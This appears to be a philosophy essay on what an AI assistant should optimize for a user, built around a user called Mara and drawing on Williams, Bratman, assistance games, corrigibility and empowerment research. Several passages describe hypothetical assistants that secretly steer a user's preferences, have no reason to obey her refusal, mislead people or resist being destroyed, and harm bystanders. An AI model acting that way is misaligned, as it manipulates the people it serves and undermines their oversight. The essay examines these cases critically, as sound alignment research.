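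This is a success for an assistant that maximizes Mara's trajectory utility. Few people would mind this kind of help in small matters, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give as examples of narrow tasks where they accept reward learning. But Mara would be furious if she found out about the strings.

Her assistant could have a different aim. It could support whatever plan she currently has, or it could protect her power to choose.

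| What happens | Maximizes her trajectory utility | Supports her current plan | Protects her power to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is happy with the cello, but Portuguese would score higher | Quietly makes the cello harder | Books her a good room | Books her a good room and mentions the tutor |
| She says she is giving up the cello | Helps if that raises her score | Has to decide whether this is a new plan or a bad day | Checks that she means it, then helps |
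| She wants to sell her cello | Helps if that raises her score | Helps if selling it is part of her plan | Hesitates, because she would lose an option |

An assistant can avoid tricking a person by supporting her plan or by protecting her choices, but both approaches have problems when she changes her mind or wants to close off an option.

### Integrity and self-governance

Bernard Williams's integrity objection helps explain what is wrong with the trickery. In his half of *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973), Williams considers someone whose project conflicts with the greatest total happiness. A utilitarian will tell him that the calculation already included the satisfaction he would get from his project, and that it wasn't enough. Williams finds this answer perfectly reasonable for many projects, but not for one around which a person has built his life. Giving such a project more weight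 because abandoning it would be so disagreeable doesn't answer his objection. Williams thinks people's actions should flow from the convictions they most identify with, and that utilitarianism turns each person into a "channel" between everyone's projects and the best outcome.

Part of this objection doesn't apply to Mara's assistant, which counts only her projects and never asks her to set them aside for strangers. But the decision to stop playing still comes from the assistant's calculation about her attachment to the cello, not from the attachment itself.

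*Williams's integrity objection as a psychological problem* takes Williams to mean that people who accept utilitarianism are psychologically unable to be committed to their projects. On that reading, Mara could stay committed by leaving the calculations to her assistant and not thinking about them, but the arrangement would then depend on her ignorance. Williams criticizes his co-author, J. J. C. Smart, on similar grounds. Smart wanted people to praise and blame each other according to what would do the most good, and Williams replies that blame loses much of its effect once people know that nobody is asking whether they deserve it.

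Bratman's account of self-governance raises the same problem. He holds that people govern themselves when their own standpoint guides what they do, and that this standpoint includes their plans and their policies about how much weight to give different considerations. Bratman says that Ulysses, tied to the mast, successfully manages himself but does not govern himself when the sirens call, because the ropes prevent it. Mara is worse off than Ulysses because he chose to be tied.

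A defender of trajectory utility may reply that Mara's utility function already includes everything she cares about, so she would want whatever scores highest. If so, the assistant could usually just tell her what that is. If she hasn't realized how much she would enjoy Portuguese, the information should change her mind. The case is harder if she understands the figures and still chooses the cello. Perhaps the function is wrong, or perhaps she is making a mistake by her own standards. Even a friend who could prove it was a mistake would have no right to hide her strings. Mara can take up, revise or drop a project on her own authority, without first showing that doing so is best. She also doesn't need anyone to release her from it, as she would from a promise.

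A person with this kind of authority can still delegate decisions. Millgram points out that many people let others run their lives, and that those who give the orders rightly expect the people following them to plan consistently. If Mara had told the assistant to pick her evening classes and not to bother her with the reasons, it could have booked the tutor without wronging her. Her permission would matter even though her evenings and her score might be the same without it.

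### Recording that she chose

The defender can add this missing fact to the history. Suppose Mara's utility function subtracts 10 from any life in which someone secretly steers her. Tricking her now yields 103 − 10 = 93, less than the 100 from the cello, so the assistant orders the strings.

However, if her best life with Portuguese scored 115, tricking her would score 115 − 1 − 10 = 104, and the assistant would do it. It isn't absurd that a large enough gain could justify tricking someone, since most of us would hide the car keys from a drunk friend. But it seems wrong for the size of that gain to depend on how much Mara minds. Someone who hardly cares who wins an election has as much right to her own vote as someone who cares a great deal.

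The history also has to record more than the fact that Mara signed up for Portuguese herself, or the noisy radiator won't count as steering. There are many intermediate cases, such as mentioning the tutor just after a bad practice session. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that an assistant would need to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate ways of changing someone's values, and that it isn't obvious how to do this.

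### An assistant that isn't sure

Another reply is to keep the assistant uncertain about the person's utility function. In an assistance game, the person and the assistant share one utility function, but only the person knows it at first, so the assistant has to learn it from what she does. As *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* explains, such an assistant can have a reason to leave its off switch working, because her decision to switch it off is evidence about what she wants.

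Suppose the assistant is deciding whether to book the tutor. Mara gains 2 from a booking that helps her and loses 3 from one that doesn't. The assistant can book at once or ask her first, and she gives the wrong answer one time in ten.

| Assistant's confidence that the tutor would help | Expected gain from booking at once | Expected gain from asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1.95 | 1.78 |

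An assistant that is 60 per cent confident should ask the person, but above about 93 per cent it does better not to, because her mistakes would then do more harm than its own. In general, whether the assistant defers depends on how uncertain it is and how rational the person is, as described in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025).

Since behaviour reveals so little about a person's utility function, a real assistant might remain uncertain for a long time, and Mara would benefit from its uncertainty. But we supposed that this assistant knows her utility, so it learns nothing from her "no" and has no reason to obey. In an assistance game she has a say because she is a good source of information, and she loses that say when the assistant no longer needs the information.

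*The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that being unsure which utility function someone has is different from being unsure whether she has one. If Mara hasn't ranked two careers, an assistant of this kind will treat her hesitation as a gap in its own knowledge and keep trying to find out which one she prefers.

A designer could instead put deference first. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes a strict order in which obeying commands and preserving access to the off switch come before the assistant's task, so the assistant can't override them, however confident it is about the task. It also requires truthfulness, which Mara needs because she can't overrule a decision she doesn't know about. But the paper shows that responding to correction and doing good are logically independent, so an assistant that stops whenever she tells it to could still be useless to her.

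### Steering people who haven't decided

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about people whose preferences are still unformed. Suppose Mara can't yet choose between being a cellist and being a translator in Lisbon, but her assistant's utility function scores the cellist's life at 8 and the translator's at 8.1. The assistant then has a reason to show her more advertisements for jobs in Lisbon until she prefers to go. Afterwards her preferences will match its utility function, so it will seem to have served her well.

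They also describe an incentive that arises when an assistant's reward depends on its instructions. Let R(s, c) be its reward in situation s when the current context, such as the user's latest instruction, is c. An assistant that cares about its total over time has the utility

U(ξ) = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

where ξ now records the contexts as well as the situations. Suppose the assistant earns 6 a week for helping with the cello, which is difficult, and 10 a week for helping with Portuguese. If Mara asks for help with the cello for four weeks, obeying her earns 24. If the assistant spends the first week talking her into Portuguese and earns nothing, it can earn 30 in the other three. So it has a reason to change what she asks for, even if R describes good help with each subject perfectly.

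As a remedy, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant incomplete preferences, so that it compares two histories only if they contain the same contexts at the same times. Four weeks of cello requests would then be neither better nor worse than one week of cello requests followed by three of Portuguese, and the extra 6 would give the assistant no reason to persuade her to switch. It would still try to do well at whatever she asked. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale, and that uncertainty about the utility function, or carefully balancing the rewards, might also work. If both subjects earned 10 a week, for example, the assistant would gain nothing by persuading her.

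They would rather align a general assistant with an ideal of good assistance than with anyone's preferences. The assistant would still learn what Mara prefers, but it would learn separately how to help her. When a choice was hard, it would help her understand the options rather than try to optimize her life. On this view, a trajectory utility could describe Mara well and still be the wrong thing for her assistant to maximize.

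### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues also want a better description. They point out that someone who puts her career before her relationships may be ambitious or giving in to social pressure, and her preference ordering is the same either way. They call for "thick" models of value, which would separate values from passing tastes, pressure and addiction, and represent how one value supports another. For example, an assistant asked about health might find out that the user wants vitality and joy, not just to live as long as possible.

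A thick model should also distinguish a change of values that a person would endorse on reflection from one caused by pressure or manipulation. Mara ranks Portuguese above the cello after months in the room with the radiator, but she might have reached the same ranking by thinking it over. The defender could add the cause of each change to the history, but would then need a theory of which causes matter. Edelman and colleagues make the same point about economists who "launder" preferences to remove the effects of bias, since someone has to decide what counts as a bias.

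They acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Heitzig and Potham (2026) object in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that an approach based on values seems to require an AI to understand even more about what things mean to people. A thick model could also make an assistant bossier. If it knows that Mara values seeing things through, it might conclude that she doesn't really want to quit, but a better account of her values doesn't settle whether she or the assistant gets to apply them.

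### Protecting her options

An assistant might try to keep Mara's options open without guessing what she values. Researchers call a person's ability to affect what happens "empowerment". If two people are locked in separate rooms and only one has a key, the one with the key has more empowerment. They usually measure it as the mutual information between a person's actions and the states that follow, which is roughly how much we could learn about where she will end up from knowing what she does.

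Heitzig and Potham prefer to count the goals a person could reach:

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

C(g) is her chance of reaching goal g, discounted for delay. They suggest ζ = 2, which favours reliable options. If Mara is certain to learn whichever subject she chooses, the cello or Portuguese, her power is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the noisy room cuts her chance of learning the cello to a half, her power falls to log₂(1 + 0.25), or about 0.32 bits. An assistant that maximized her power would therefore have ordered the strings, without needing to know which subject was better for her.

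There is some evidence that this works on a small scale. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes a simulation in which a robot shared a grid with a person stuck behind a locked door. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, open the door and move out of the way.

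Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to an assistant for programmers. They trained the assistant to continue programs that people had written, but only as far as the text was predictable to a language model. Suppose each of the next three words has a probability of 0.9 and the fourth is equally likely to be any of four words. The probability of the whole continuation is 0.73 after three words and 0.18 after four, so with a threshold of one half the assistant writes three words and leaves the fourth to the programmer. The 18 participants in a study preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 per cent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often, though it made 38 per cent fewer of them.

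An assistant that maximizes trajectory utility could book Mara's usual room and let her choose the subject. But after fifty evenings of cello, her choice of subject is as predictable as her choice of room. A predictable decision can still be important, such as the decision to keep a promise by someone who reliably keeps them.

Commitment creates a bigger problem, because people often want fewer options. Zhao, in an online comment, mentions tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and protesters who volunteer to be tied to a tree. Similarly, Mara might sell her cello to stop wondering whether to go back to it. Heitzig and Potham offer a partial answer: having sold the cello can be one of the goals she can reach, so their robot would eventually obey, though it might ask her to confirm first. In their model of someone who makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time, one request for confirmation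 raises her chance of getting what she wants from 89 to 96 per cent, after a small discount for delay. A second request would lower it slightly. But a robot that gives more weight to her future power will ask more often, and at some point Mara would feel nagged.

An assistant can also promote people's power by dubious means. Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot might mislead people about each other's behaviour if correct beliefs would make them less able to reach their goals. It would usually let people pause it but stop them from destroying it, because destroying it would end its help for good.

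Other people can be harmed as well. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) trained simulated robots to increase one person's influence while a bystander was present. In one layout, the robot blocked a hallway with a box, which helped the user but left the bystander with less influence and less reward. This happened with all four measures of influence they tried. When the robot aimed to empower both people, it harmed the bystander much less, but the user's reward fell significantly.

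### One interference to prevent two

Even an assistant that cares equally about everyone's power may not respect each person's choices. Suppose Mara, Tom and Ines can each choose between two evening courses. The school orchestra is short of strings, and a clerk is about to enrol Tom and Ines, who both play the violin, without asking them. The assistant has no time to contact anybody, but it can prevent this by enrolling Mara, because one cellist would be enough. That would leave two people free to choose instead of one, but it would take away Mara's choice.

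Promoting people's power to choose favours enrolling her, because one person then loses her choice and two keep theirs. Heitzig and Potham combine the power of different people as follows:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The sum is over people, I is each person's power in bits, and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. With ξ = 1, enrolling Mara gives P = −log₂(1 + ½ + ½) = −1. Leaving her alone gives P = −log₂(½ + 1 + 1), or about −1.32, which is worse. With ξ = 1, the formula does protect a person's last choice, because no gain to one other person who already has a choice can make up for taking it away. But Tom and Ines would lose their last choices if Mara were left alone, so this protection doesn't help her, and no larger ξ would change the result.

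Someone who respects Mara's choices would say that the assistant may not enrol her without permission, even to stop the clerk from doing the same thing to two other people. This needn't be an absolute rule. In Williams's example, Jim can shoot one prisoner, or refuse and let a soldier called Pedro shoot twenty. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, but that we can't establish this just by counting deaths, because it also matters whether Jim or Pedro does the killing. Saving twenty lives may justify many acts that a place in an orchestra doesn't.

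The defender can use the repair that worked for Abe, who could prevent two broken promises by breaking his own. The function would give the assistant's own interferences more weight than the clerk's, which gets this case right. But suppose the assistant foresees that it will itself trick Mara twice next month unless it tricks her once today. All three interferences would be its own and get the same extra weight, so the function favours tricking her now. To rule this out, the function must give special weight to what the assistant is doing at this moment. It can do so, but it then amounts to a rule against tricking her, and its numbers no longer measure how well her life goes.

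### Outdated plans

An assistant that took commitments too seriously would also fail to respect Mara. Suppose that at 20 she told it to keep her practising every evening until she was 30 and to ignore her excuses. At 27 she has lost interest, but the assistant is still turning down dinner invitations for her. It is interfering with her life, even though she once asked it to.

Williams remarks that "seriousness is not necessarily the same as persistence", since a project can be what only one part of a person's life is about. Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) defends only "a modest plan conservatism", so even the philosopher most associated with sticking to plans wouldn't expect her to continue just because of an instruction she gave seven years ago.

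But the assistant can't ignore earlier instructions altogether. A smoker who asks a friend to hide his cigarettes doesn't want the friend to hand them over as soon as he asks. A real change of mind usually outlasts a temptation, so the assistant could refuse in the evening, ask the person again the next morning, and then do as they say. It should also ask from time to time whether an old plan still stands, even if the person hasn't complained.

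The assistant shouldn't demand a good reason from Mara for stopping. Many people stop playing an instrument without ever deciding to. Edelman and colleagues want models that can tell a considered change of values from drift due to outside pressure. Such models would help an assistant notice that something was wrong with the practice room. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant lets people's values change through exploration, reflection, an act of will "or even drift". If Mara seems to be losing heart, the assistant can offer to find her a quieter room. If she says she just doesn't feel like playing any more, it should cancel the booking.
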